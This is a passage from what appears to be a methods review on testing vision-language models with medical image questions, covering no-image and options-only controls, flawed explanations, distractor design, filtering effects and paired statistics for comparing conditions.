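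Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points for three of the models and by 15 points for Gemma-3-27B, so some of the reasons are for answers the model wouldn't normally give. A tester can reduce this problem by asking each question with and without a request for reasons, and grading the reasons only where the two answers agree.

All four models answered without extended reasoning, and larger models or those that reason at length may do better. Two of the four can't accept images, so this part of the study concerns reasoning about text.

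### The same examination with the wrong images

The two Gemma models do accept images, so the researchers gave them 171 image questions from the same examination in three versions.

| Model | Right image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

Showing the models the correct image made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Allowing for chance, it could have added at most about 3 percentage points compared with showing no image. Removing the image or swapping it for another changed 13% to 20% of the answers, but the models gained about as many correct answers as they lost.

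Part of the explanation is that the models could often answer from the text alone. Gemma-3-27B answered 58% of the questions correctly in all three versions, and MedGemma-27B 56%. But Gemma-3-27B got about 30% wrong without the image, so the right image could have helped with many questions. Either the images for those questions don't settle the answer, or the model can't read them well enough. Comparing doctors' scores with and without the images would help to decide which.

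### Misread images behind right answers

In the best-known study of flawed explanations, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues gave 207 NEJM Image Challenge questions to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could take images. They prompted it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason its way to an answer. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, graded these three parts of its responses against the journal's explanations.

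GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the physicians did without looking anything up (77.8%). But 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169, had at least one flaw. Of all its correct answers, 27.2% had a flawed image description, 12.4% had flawed reasoning and 8.9% had flawed medical knowledge. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't realise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. In another it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar eye condition.

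These rates depend a good deal on the grader. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, which suggests weaker graders missed some.

Newer models still seem to have more trouble with the image than with the medical knowledge. For each of 1,500 questions, *OpenMedReason* turned a reference explanation into a checklist of visual findings, medical facts and links between the evidence and the answer. GPT-5 mini then checked how many of these items each model's explanation stated correctly.

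| Model | Visual findings | Medical facts | Links to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.6% | 69.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.9% | 70.8% | 80.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% |

All three models did worst on the visual findings. These figures cover right and wrong answers together and count omissions as failures, so they don't show whether models have improved since GPT-4V. GPT-5 mini also graded its own output, although a second judge, from the Gemini family, ranked the models in the same order.

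### Counting the errors step by step

To find where explanations go wrong, Yao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to split each explanation on MedThinkVQA into short steps. GPT-5 then judged whether each step was true, whether it was critical to the diagnosis and, if it was false, what kind or kinds of error it contained.

The table shows their results for GPT-5's own explanations.

| | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
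|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,903 | 2,522 |
| False steps | 592 (15%) | 917 (36%) |
| False steps with an image error | 374 (63%) | 585 (64%) |
| False steps with a reasoning error | 167 (28%) | 416 (45%) |
| False steps with a knowledge error | 91 (15%) | 271 (30%) |
| False critical steps | 52 of 1,264 (4%) | 130 of 520 (25%) |

Even when GPT-5 chose the right diagnosis, about one in seven steps in its explanation was false, and most of the false steps involved misreading an image. Few of those errors were in critical steps. An explanation can therefore contain a false finding and still reach the right diagnosis for good reasons, so testers should count critical errors separately.

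GPT-5 was judging its own work, which might make it lenient. Two medical experts checked 202 steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44, including 34 image errors. Their agreement with GPT-5's verdicts was good (0.70 and 0.84 on the same scale as before), so the main finding doesn't depend on GPT-5's judgment alone.

### Asking for a description before the diagnosis

GPT-4V had the answer options while it was describing the image. This is a weakness, because the word "pneumothorax" in the options may lead a model to report a collapsed lung. It is safer to ask for the findings and their location before showing any options, then compare the reply with a radiologist's report. Location is harder to guess, so "a fine line inside the ribs on the right" is easier to test than "signs of lung disease".

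A tester can also pass the description to a second model that isn't given the image. If the second model reaches the right diagnosis, the description must have contained useful information, though it may not have come from the image.

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tried this with four small open models and 100 images for each of four conditions. Half of the images showed the condition. They used GPT-5.1 to determine from each description whether the condition was present. They report that this recovered some diagnostic information that direct questions had missed, mainly for pneumonia and skin cancer, but that results for breast cancer on tissue slides stayed near chance.

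The evidence for that recovery is weak. The researchers mostly rely on the F1 score, which combines how many of the positive cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are right. When half the images are positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 67%. GPT-5.1 got the same F1 when it answered from MedGemma's descriptions of skin lesions, and only 55% of its answers were correct. For pneumonia, MedGemma's F1 rose from 59% to 64%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 70%.

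Some of the prompts also named the condition a physician would use the description to diagnose. This could lead the model to mention signs of that condition, so a tester should leave it out of the prompt.

### Marking the region or supplying the findings

If a model fails because it can't see the finding, helping it see should raise its score. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (March 2026) tried two kinds of help on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images. These were the coordinates of a box around the relevant region and a description of the image by a stronger model. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table gives accuracy for three of the four models.

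| Model | Way of answering | Image only | With box | With description | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 74.0% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | Step by step | 68.7% | 75.7% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.0% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Lingshu-7B | Step by step | 75.8% | 82.8% | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
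| Hulu-Med-7B | Step by step | 63.2% | 72.3% | 71.8% | 77.9% |

Both kinds of help usually raised accuracy, especially when the model reasoned step by step. Wrong boxes and descriptions lowered step-by-step accuracy, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gains. The researchers conclude that perception is the bottleneck, because a model that misreads the image early bases the rest of its reasoning on the mistake.

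Marking a region with a box and describing the finding in words test different things. A box tells the junior doctor where to look, and the doctor may then notice the edge of the lung. A doctor who is told that there is a line with no lung markings beyond it doesn't need to see anything. If only the description helps the model, it probably can't interpret the region even when shown where to look.

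Yao and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave models radiologists' summaries of the imaging findings. On 200 MedThinkVQA cases, the summaries raised GPT-5's accuracy by 42 points, from about 46% to 88%, and MedGemma-27B's by 41.5 points. When the models wrote their own findings or captions and then used them, accuracy fell by 3 to 12.5 points.

These results are good evidence that the models have enough medical knowledge to choose a diagnosis once the findings are described in words. They don't prove that difficulty reading the images accounts for all 42 points. The radiologists presumably knew the diagnosis when they wrote the summaries, so they could include only the findings that mattered. A summary may also come close to naming the disease, or let the model eliminate distractors that it couldn't reject before.

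A tester can check for this by giving the model the summary without the images. If accuracy stays just as high, the model is answering from the summary, and its score with both is no evidence that the summary helped it read the images. It would also help if a radiologist who doesn't know the diagnosis wrote the findings.

### Why a convincing explanation proves little

Models write fluent descriptions of images they never received, as they did in the *Mirage* tests. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blank images and read the models' explanations. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 79.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 82.8% to 77.2%.

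In one question the missing image was an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from a patient with complete heart block. GPT-5 mini reported a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones. The tracing would show this, and the answer was right, but the model had presumably inferred these findings from a diagnosis suggested by the text. Felizzi and colleagues also saw models give the same answer when a question was paired with different images, and support it with contradictory descriptions. They don't report how often this happened.

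Grading the findings against a reference doesn't solve the problem, because a model can guess findings correctly. When *OpenMedReason* used blank images, its published changes imply that GPT-5 mini still stated about 32% of the expected visual findings correctly, Gemini 3 Flash about 34%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 13%. Some of these findings may be as simple as the type of scan, which the question often reveals.

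The tester should ask for findings twice, once with the real image and once with a blank one. A finding that appears in both answers is not evidence that the model used the image. Lesion erasure is a stricter version of this comparison.

A model may also report a true finding without using it. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 correctly noticed that the collarbone was raised but diagnosed a posterior dislocation of the shoulder. The raised collarbone fitted the true diagnosis, a dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade.

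A plausible explanation can also mislead whoever checks it. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot false statements about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of them when no explanation was given, but 70% when the statement came with a clinician's rationale. A rationale written by a language model instead raised the figure to 96%. In all three conditions, only about half of the statements it flagged were false, so it was a poor checker even without a rationale. A tester who uses a model as a judge should have it compare individual findings with a doctor's report, without showing it the full argument.

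Asking for an explanation can change the score the tester is trying to measure. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, reasoning step by step lowered each of the seven models' average score across five medical benchmarks, by 1.4 to 14.3 points. Gu and colleagues found the same on about 100 NEJM and VQA-RAD questions for every model except o4-mini. But on MedThinkVQA, the built-in reasoning modes of several models raised their accuracy. A tester should therefore report the score with and without the request for an explanation.

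### When the prompt asks for elimination

Some developers want their models to eliminate options. *MM-PoE* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2024) describes a two-step method for questions with images. The model first scores every option for plausibility, and the program masks those that score below the average. The model then scores the remaining options again, and the program picks the one with the highest score.

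Little evidence supports the method so far. Chakrabarty and Pal tested two small models on school science questions and diagrams, with four options each. Accuracy was 26.5% to 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the method beat all five ordinary scoring methods in only two of the four comparisons. They didn't test it on medical images, and today's much stronger models may respond differently.

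If a tool is meant to rule out diagnoses, such as one that checks a doctor's short list, the tester should measure how often it discards the correct diagnosis and whether its exclusions change when the image no longer supports them. MM-PoE produces only scores, so a doctor who wants to know why it ruled out a pneumothorax would have to ask the model separately, and the reply might not describe how the model produced the scores.

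## Building and repairing question sets

Most option cues get into a question during writing, so a careful writer can keep many of them out. The writer should first choose distractors that fit both the stem and the gross appearance of the image, then match the options in length and detail, and finally balance the answers across the set. The no-image and options-only tests then show which items still need repair and which to discard.

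### Choosing distractors

A good distractor looks possible both to someone who has read only the stem and to someone who has only glanced at the image. All four distractors on the pneumothorax item fail the second check, because the student in the doorway can see that the film mainly shows the lungs.

Butsanets and colleagues built the second check into RadImageNet-VQA, which they released in December 2025. It has about 750,000 CT and MRI images that experts had already labelled, with questions that a program generated from templates. Nearly all of the images are for training models, and the benchmark uses 1,000. When a question asks about disease, the program takes the distractors from diseases of the same body region and always adds "no pathology seen". The options for a knee scan might include a torn meniscus and a damaged ligament, but not gallstones.

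Without the images, models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, which is chance for four options. On the medical part of MMMU, they scored clearly above chance without the images.

The results with images show why the body region of the distractors matters. On the disease questions, InternVL3.5-14B scored highest with 47.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.4% and GPT-5 scored 41.2%. All three scored about 89% or 90% when asked which body region the scan showed. They could therefore have rejected most diseases of other regions, and using such diseases as distractors would probably have raised their scores a great deal.

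The distractors only partly explain the no-image result, because the stems also contain no patient history to reason from. Clues may also remain even when the score is near chance. Judging by the published counts, about half of the benchmark's 193 lung images are normal. A solver that chose "no pathology seen" whenever the other options were lung diseases would get about half of those questions right without a scan. The models in the study had no way to learn this pattern, but a model trained on similar questions might.

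A plausible distractor may turn out to be true of the image. Each image in RadImageNet-VQA has only one disease label, although a patient can have several diseases. The abdomen labels include "liver disease" and "liver lesion", and a scan could easily show both. A doctor should confirm that every distractor is wrong for its image.

The options should then match in length and detail. Having one person write them all helps, because a solver may learn to tell a radiologist's diagnosis from a language model's alternatives. Raman and colleagues also recommend stems that don't refer to the options, so that the same item can be used for free-text answers.

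### One option set, rewritten

The rewritten pneumothorax item might look like this. A bulla, an air-filled space inside the lung, can look much like a pneumothorax on an X-ray.

| | Original option | Rewritten option |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fractured collarbone | Pneumothorax on the left |
| B | Perforated duodenal ulcer | Large bulla on the right |
| C | Pneumothorax on the right, with partial collapse of the lung | Pneumothorax on the right |
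| D | Hiatus hernia | Large bulla on the left |
| E | Dislocated shoulder | No abnormality |

The student in the doorway can no longer rule out any of the five options, because they all fit a picture of lungs. The junior doctor who missed the edge of the lung chooses E and loses the mark. The radiologist has to see which side the line is on and which way it curves, because the edge of a collapsed lung usually bulges towards the chest wall and the wall of a bulla usually curves the other way.

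Both diseases appear on both sides so that a solver can't find the correct option by picking the one with the most in common with the rest. If the distractors had been a left pneumothorax, a right bulla and a right pleural effusion, the correct option would have shared its disease with one of them and its side with the other two.

The colleague on the phone might still reject "No abnormality", reasoning that examiners rarely show normal films, and then guess right 25% of the time instead of 20%. Fixing this requires changing the set rather than this item, by including enough normal films for "No abnormality" to be right fairly often.

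A doctor would also have to check that this patient has no bulla, since a burst bulla is one cause of a pneumothorax.

### Why more options are not enough

Adding options to a question lowers a solver's expected score only if the solver cannot eliminate all of them, because the score in the accuracy formula depends on how many options remain after elimination. A solver that rejects eight of ten options has the same 50% chance as one that rejects three of five.

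MMLU-Pro is a natural test of the idea. It is a version of MMLU that drops questions most models answered correctly and raises the number of options from four to ten. Raman and colleagues gave models the options from both sets without the questions. To compare the results fairly, they rescaled each score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, the same calculation as the correction for guessing.

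Nearly all the models without extended reasoning did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, as MMLU-Pro's developers would have hoped. But they still scored roughly 0.05 to 0.10 on this scale, or 14.5% to 19% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. The reasoning models scored higher on the same scale with MMLU-Pro's ten-option lists than the other models did with MMLU's four-option lists.

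Raman and colleagues conclude that harder distractors alone are not enough to fix the problem. They used text questions, so the size of the effect may differ for lists of diagnoses, but the reason for it probably still applies. How hard a distractor is depends on the solver, and a stronger model may rule out one that an earlier model chose. It may also be difficult to find nine wrong diagnoses that fit a medical image, and those that fit poorly add almost nothing.

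### Balancing the whole set

Rewriting single items can't fix base rates, because they depend on how often each answer is right across the whole set.

*NeuroQA*, released in May 2026, shows how far balancing can go. It has 56,953 questions about brain MRI scans from 12 collections of patient data, and a program generated them from 203 templates. Before balancing, a solver without images could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions right. The developers took these steps:

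- They set thresholds at the median of each collection of patients, so that a question such as whether the hippocampus is larger than usual has "yes" as its answer about half the time.
- They removed templates in which one answer was right more than 95% of the time, and thinned out those in which it was right 70% to 95% of the time.
- They made "yes" and "no" equally common for each template within each collection.
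- They moved the correct options around until each of the four positions held 25% of them.
- They deleted the names of the collections from the questions, since a name can reveal which disease the patients were recruited for.

Afterwards, a rule that always gives the most common answer for each template scored 44.6%, 5.1 points above chance. Chance is 39.5% because the set mixes yes-or-no questions with four-option ones. In the developers' comparison with six other medical sets, scores without images ranged from 13.3 points above chance for PathVQA to 29.1 points above chance for the health and medicine part of MMMU.

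On the public test questions, the same kind of rule scored 49.4%, or 9.9 points above chance. It got 57.4% of the yes-or-no questions right and 38.1% of the multiple-choice ones, where chance is 25%. Balancing the positions of the correct options doesn't balance their content, so if "No changes" is usually right for a template, a solver can pick it wherever it appears. The yes-or-no result probably arose because the developers balanced the full pool before dividing it, which left some templates with uneven numbers of yes and no answers in the test portion. Balancing each portion after dividing the set would be safer.

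The rule is also a weak opponent. A language model trained on the 40,355 training questions without their scans might well find more.

Balancing a question set can't make up for images that don't contain the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best vision-language model on the public test questions, scored 47.5%, lower than the rule did. This is partly because 72 of the templates require facts, such as a clinical score, for which a scan gives only indirect evidence. Two clinicians averaged 50.0% on questions that a reader can answer by looking at the image and 42.1% on the others.

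A wrong answer key can make a question look well designed. While reviewing the tumour questions, the developers compared the side given in the written reports with the side on the scan for 220 patients. The two agreed 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, so the developers removed the questions about sides. Those questions would all have passed a no-image test, because nobody can beat chance when the answers are effectively random.

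### Repairing an item or discarding it

When an item fails the no-image or options-only test, the writer has to find the clue before deciding what to do. Option wording is the easiest to repair. If the history gives the diagnosis away, the item may need a new stem, unless a doctor would need that history to read the image. In that case, the item tests something other than recognition, and the tester should label it accordingly.

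Wang and colleagues published the instructions that GPT-5.4 followed to repair option cues, and a human editor could use them. When the editor lengthens distractors to hide a long correct option, at least one distractor should end up five or more characters longer than that option. The editor may spell out an abbreviation or state what the option already implies, but may not add a new finding or padding such as "as clinically appropriate".

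Absolute words need more care. Changing "always" to "sometimes" in the distractor "Melanoma always spreads to the liver" would make the statement true and give the item a second correct answer. The editor should replace the claim with another false one, or drop the item if there isn't one.

Many items can't be repaired. GPT-5.4 rewrote 375 questions for length, and 306 of them passed the checks. Images are harder to repair than text. In 65 cases, text inside the image gave away the answer, and only 15 of these could be edited directly. Wang and colleagues advise discarding items in which a tube or an implant reveals the answer, because erasing it would change the image's medical content.

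The editor should test repaired items again. When medical experts reviewed 150 repairs, they judged that 91 had properly reduced the cue, 57 had only partly reduced it and two had not helped. Repairs can also create a new pattern. If an editor lengthens a distractor in every item, the longest option will always be wrong. Across the set, the correct option should be the longest about as often as any other option.

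Screening with ordinary models will miss some clues. Wang and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on question stems and options without the images. It scored 87.8% on AMBOSS questions it had not seen in training, where chance was 17.2%. For a set like that, writing new questions is better than repairing the existing ones.

Screening will also flag sound items. GPT-5.4 nano scored 20.3% on MedXpertQA-MM with only the options and 24.8% without the image, little better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But it got 36.7% of the questions right in at least one of the two tests, close to the 36% expected from two independent guesses. An editor who discarded all of those questions would lose over a third of the set, mostly because of lucky guesses.

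### Keeping only what models can't answer without the image

Filtering removes questions that models can answer without the image and leaves the rest unedited. Asadi and colleagues propose a version called B-Clean, in which every model being compared first answers the questions without the images. The tester removes each question that any model got right, and all the models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

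They applied it to three models and three sets. The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after the filter.

| Question set | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

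Asadi and colleagues point out that the ranking changed on two of the three sets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, but their scores after filtering differed by only about 10 answers on MedXpertQA-MM and about 5 on MMMU-Pro, which could easily be chance.

About a quarter of each set survived, but the other three quarters were not necessarily faulty, because the filter also removes questions that a model guesses correctly by chance. If three models guessed at random, at least one would correctly answer 49% of five-option questions, however well written. With ten models, the figure would be 89%. Using more models in the filter therefore leaves fewer questions, even from a perfect set.

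The MicroVQA counts suggest that luck played a large part there. If the three models' successes without images had been independent, about 219 questions would have remained after filtering, and 240 did. If the filter had mainly removed a fixed group of questions with obvious clues, the models would have solved more of the same questions, and more would have remained.

Wang and colleagues combined filtering with repair to make MedQA-MM (September 2026). They started from 4,432 questions in MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-HM and kept 1,000 that were difficult and seemed to depend on the image. Accuracy on these was 5.21% without the image, 12.33% with the options only, 28.47% with the image and options, and 26.59% with the full input.

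Random guessing would score 20% on the first two sources and about 26% on the third. Models without the image scored far below that, and models given everything did little better.

### The selection effect

A score far below chance is a sign that question selection lowered the score. A solver that never looks at the image and always gives the same answer to the same question will get about 200 of 1,000 five-option questions right by luck. If a filter then removes every question the solver answered correctly without the image, the same solver will score 0% on the roughly 800 that remain.

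A solver that guesses afresh each time would still score 20% on the filtered questions. Most models probably fall somewhere between the two. If a blind solver repeats its earlier answer on a share s of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest, its expected accuracy after filtering is:

A = (1 − s)/k

With five options and s at one half, that is 10%.

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA questions therefore doesn't show that it reads microscope images worse than chance. Under this simple model, the score means that GPT-5.1 recognised the answer in about 15% of the remaining images if it always repeats its guesses, and in about 6% if it repeats half of them. The tester can estimate s by running the no-image test twice and counting how many answers stay the same.

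The effect also distorts the apparent benefit of the image. On MedQA-MM, adding the image to the stem and options raised accuracy from 5.21% to 26.59%. But a model that made new random guesses when it received the image would rise to at least 20% without using the image at all.

Filtering may also help explain why models did slightly better on MedQA-MM without the stem. It keeps questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer, so hiding that text can help. Wang and colleagues found such interference in 32 of the 300 wrong answers they checked, so it is at most part of the explanation.

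Filtering out questions that a model can answer from the text also removes some that it could have answered from the image. Suppose a model recognises the finding in 300 of 1,000 images and can answer 400 of the questions from the text. If these two abilities are unrelated, the filter removes 120 of the 300 recognised images and leaves 180 among 600 questions, which is still 30%. But cases with a typical history often have a typical image too, so the filter may remove more of the recognised images. If it removes 200, only 100 remain among the 600 questions, and the model seems to recognise just 17%.

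Faulty questions, by contrast, tend to stay in the set. When the answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer from the text doesn't match the key, so the filter keeps the question. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and the filter removes three quarters of the sound questions but only half of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Medical experts reviewed 70 wrong answers on MedQA-MM and attributed 29 mainly to a problem with the question or its data, the most common cause. They attributed 15 to misreading the image. Doctors should therefore check the answer key again after filtering.

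### Models and questions that the filter hasn't touched

A tester can avoid much of the selection effect by filtering questions with one group of models and testing only models outside that group. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing models used in the filter with models that weren't. The blind solver, for example, could score 0% if its own answers helped to choose the questions and 20% if they didn't.

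Held-out models aren't fully independent of the models used for filtering, because models often learn from similar text and make similar guesses. The tester should therefore give the held-out models the no-image test on the filtered questions too. A score near 1/k suggests that few usable clues remain. A score well above 1/k means the filter missed some clues, and a score well below it suggests that the held-out models share the filtering models' wrong guesses.

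New questions test the writing itself better. A writer who has learned from the failed items can prepare new ones by the same rules, and the tester can run all of them. If the rules work, models without the image should score about 20% on five-option questions. A score of 5% on unfiltered questions would be a reason to check the answer key and the scoring for mistakes.

New questions also can't have been in a model's training data, provided nobody has published them or the cases behind them. Asadi and colleagues therefore call for private or regularly updated question sets. *NeuroQA* keeps the answers to 5,581 questions private and puts each patient in only one portion of the set. It also limits how often a team can submit results, so that nobody can work out the answers by trial and error.

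## Combining the tests in one audit

To work out how a model answers a set of questions, a tester has to run several tests on the same set and compare the results question by question. The audit below is invented, including the model and all the numbers. The model answers 500 five-option questions about medical images, and most of the questions include a short patient history.

| Condition | Right answers | Accuracy |
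|---|---|---|
| Full input | 320 | 64% |
| No image | 250 | 50% |
| Unrelated image | 240 | 48% |
| Options only | 150 | 30% |
| Free-text answer, with the image | 180 | 36% |

### What each comparison permits

The options-only score is 10 points above chance, so the options contain some clues to the answers. Adding the stem raises the score by another 20 points. The model can therefore answer many of these questions without the image, though this doesn't show that it ignores the image when it has one.

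The model scores 16 points higher with the right image than with an unrelated one, so its score depends on what the image shows. But it could still be answering by elimination, because a model that recognized only the body part and ruled out answers that didn't fit would also score lower when the unrelated image showed a different body part.

The free-text score puts E, the gain from the options beyond blind guessing, at 15.2 points. By the accuracy formula, that corresponds to ruling out about 2.7 distractors on each item the model doesn't recognise. If recognising the finding always leads to the right written answer, the model recognises it in at most 36% of the images.

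### Why subtraction doesn't measure perception

The next table compares the full-input and no-image results item by item.

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 230 | 90 |
| Wrong with the image | 20 | 160 |

The image adds a net 70 correct answers, or 14 points, but the answers to 110 items (22%) changed between right and wrong. Zafar and colleagues report a visual benefit rate and a visual harm rate separately, although they compare the right image with a random one. Here the benefit rate would be 18% and the harm rate 4%.

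Asadi and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the scores with and without images, because it is more informative about visual understanding than accuracy alone. This difference measures how much the image adds to the score, but not how often the model recognises the finding, because the 230 items that the model gets right both times don't count towards it. A radiologist who could also have guessed the answer from the history would get these items right in both conditions, and so would a solver that never looks at the film.

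Taking the difference also counts the other 90 items as answered from the image, although the model may have only needed to identify the organ in some and may have guessed others by luck. A model could gain 14 points whether it recognises the finding in all 320 images it gets right or in none of them.

The result also depends on what replaces the image. Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, fine-tuned a small model on medical image questions and tested it on 2,000 others. After training, the model's advantage with the right image over no image rose from 15.3 to 16.6 points, but its advantage over a replacement image fell from 20.5 to 18.3. The changes are small enough to be due to chance, but two testers who each measured only one of them could easily reach opposite conclusions.

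### Testing the 90 against the 20

If the image made no difference, an item that the model gets right in only one condition would be equally likely to be right in either. McNemar's test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It ignores the 390 items with the same result both times, because they don't favour either condition. For a split of 90 to 20, the probability is less than one in a billion.

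With this many disagreements, a tester can use an approximation:

χ² = (|90 − 20| − 1)²/(90 + 20) = 43.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The *evalci* software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and this approximation otherwise.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows how large the gain could be. If b and c are the two groups of disagreements and n is the number of items, the standard error of the difference is:

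√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 10.1 to 17.9 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different items would widen the interval to 7.9–20.1 points.

By contrast, the 2-point gap between no image and an unrelated image is a net difference of 10 items. That would be significant only if the two runs differed on 20 items or fewer, which is unlikely for a model that changes its answers this often.

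These calculations assume that the items are independent, which is not true if several questions concern the same patient. *ModaLens* has 44,786 trials but only 293 patients, so it resamples whole patients to calculate its intervals. One of these intervals is about three times as wide as it would be if the trials were independent.

### Why a few dozen items are not enough

Suppose the tester had used only 50 items and found the same proportions, with 9 items answered correctly only with the image and 2 only without it. The gain would still be 14 points, but it would no longer be significant, because chance would produce a split at least this uneven 6.5% of the time. The standard-error formula would give an interval of 1.6 to 26.4 points, which excludes zero and makes the result look more certain than it is.

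Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that the usual error bars were too narrow on small question sets, both for single scores and for paired comparisons. For a single score, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate. For paired scores, they recommend a Bayesian method.

McNemar's exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all go the same way. On 40 items, six disagreements in the same direction are a difference of 15 percentage points. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a study of code translation, estimates that 100 paired cases can reliably reveal differences of about 10 points or more.

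Detecting smaller differences takes far more items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that it takes about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, assuming no random variation in a model's answers. With the variation that Miller assumes in another example, the same formula gives about 3,900.

### Repeating the runs

Repeated runs reduce random variation. In Miller's second example, a 198-question test can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. The tester should average the repeats for each item before comparing conditions, because ten answers to one question can't be treated as answers to ten independent questions. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make its answers more stable, since this can change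 the score.

Individual answers can change even when the total barely does. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, for example, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems at first and 8 in a 2026 retest, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18.

One run is weak evidence about any single item. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) collected 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without, then compared the success rates. If a model gets an item right 15 times with the image and 4 times without, the image clearly helps. The result remains ambiguous when the model is right every time in both conditions, and more runs won't resolve it.

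### From results to conclusions

Comparing the free-text answers with the other results resolves some of the ambiguity. Suppose the model's free-text answer was right on 115 of the 230 items it got right both with and without the image, and on 55 of the 90 it got right only with the image.

| Pattern of results | Items | Justified conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image, wrong in free text | 115 | Text elimination is likely, though the options may have prompted a memory | Write new distractors that are equally plausible |
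| Right only with the image, wrong in free text | 35 | Coarse visual elimination is possible, but so is luck | Use distractors from the same part of the body |
| Right only with the image, right in free text | 55 | Recognition is likely | Erase the finding, or swap in a similar image with another diagnosis |
| Right with and without the image, right in free text | 115 | Undetermined: recognition, inference from the history or memory | Ask for a free-text answer without the image |
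| Wrong with the image | 180 | Undetermined: the model may have missed the finding or misjudged what it meant | Ask what the image shows, and check the answer key |

If random changes between runs produced the 20 items that were right only without the image, similar changes probably produced about 20 of the 90 that were right only with it. Most of these would be among the 35 with a wrong free-text answer, since a model is unlikely to guess a written diagnosis correctly. That would leave only about 15 of those 35 as evidence of coarse visual elimination.

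Even the 55 items don't prove recognition, because a model that detects only that the picture shows lungs might still write "pneumothorax" when the history is typical. The best evidence for recognition therefore covers 11% of the items, and the free-text score puts the upper limit at 36%, but the 14-point difference doesn't measure either of these figures.

The tester should decide how to classify the results before seeing them. Before running the opposite-label swap, for instance, Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for sorting models into those that use the image, those that ignore it and those whose answers are unstable.

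### Where to start on a small budget

The no-image test should come first, because it needs no new material or medical staff. Next, the tester should repeat the full-input test to see how much the answers vary. If the no-image score is well above chance, the options-only test can show how much of that score comes from the options.

If the no-image score is near chance, replacing the distractors with irrelevant ones is more useful, because it can reveal coarse visual elimination that the no-image test misses.

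Free-text answers take more work, because clinicians have to check at least some of the marking. A tester who can't mark them all should start with the items answered correctly only with the image, where a correct written answer is most informative. Image swaps and lesion erasure can wait until the tester has a specific claim about recognition to test.

Running fewer tests is a better way to save money than using fewer items. Testing two conditions on 500 items can establish whether the image helps, while testing ten conditions on 50 items may leave every comparison uncertain.

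### What to publish with a score

The main audits recommend different things, and most of them are compatible. A useful report would include:

- **Scores under four inputs.** Wang and colleagues ask for results with the full input, without the image, with the options only, and with the image and options. The number of refusals should accompany each score.
- **The condition of the questions.** Wang and colleagues also want a record of where each item came from, which cues it contains, any repairs, whether experts have validated it and what risks remain.
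- **A profile of the question set.** Gu and colleagues had clinicians rate benchmarks on ten features, such as how much visual detail they require. They recommend reporting scores by type of benchmark instead of averaging over all of them.
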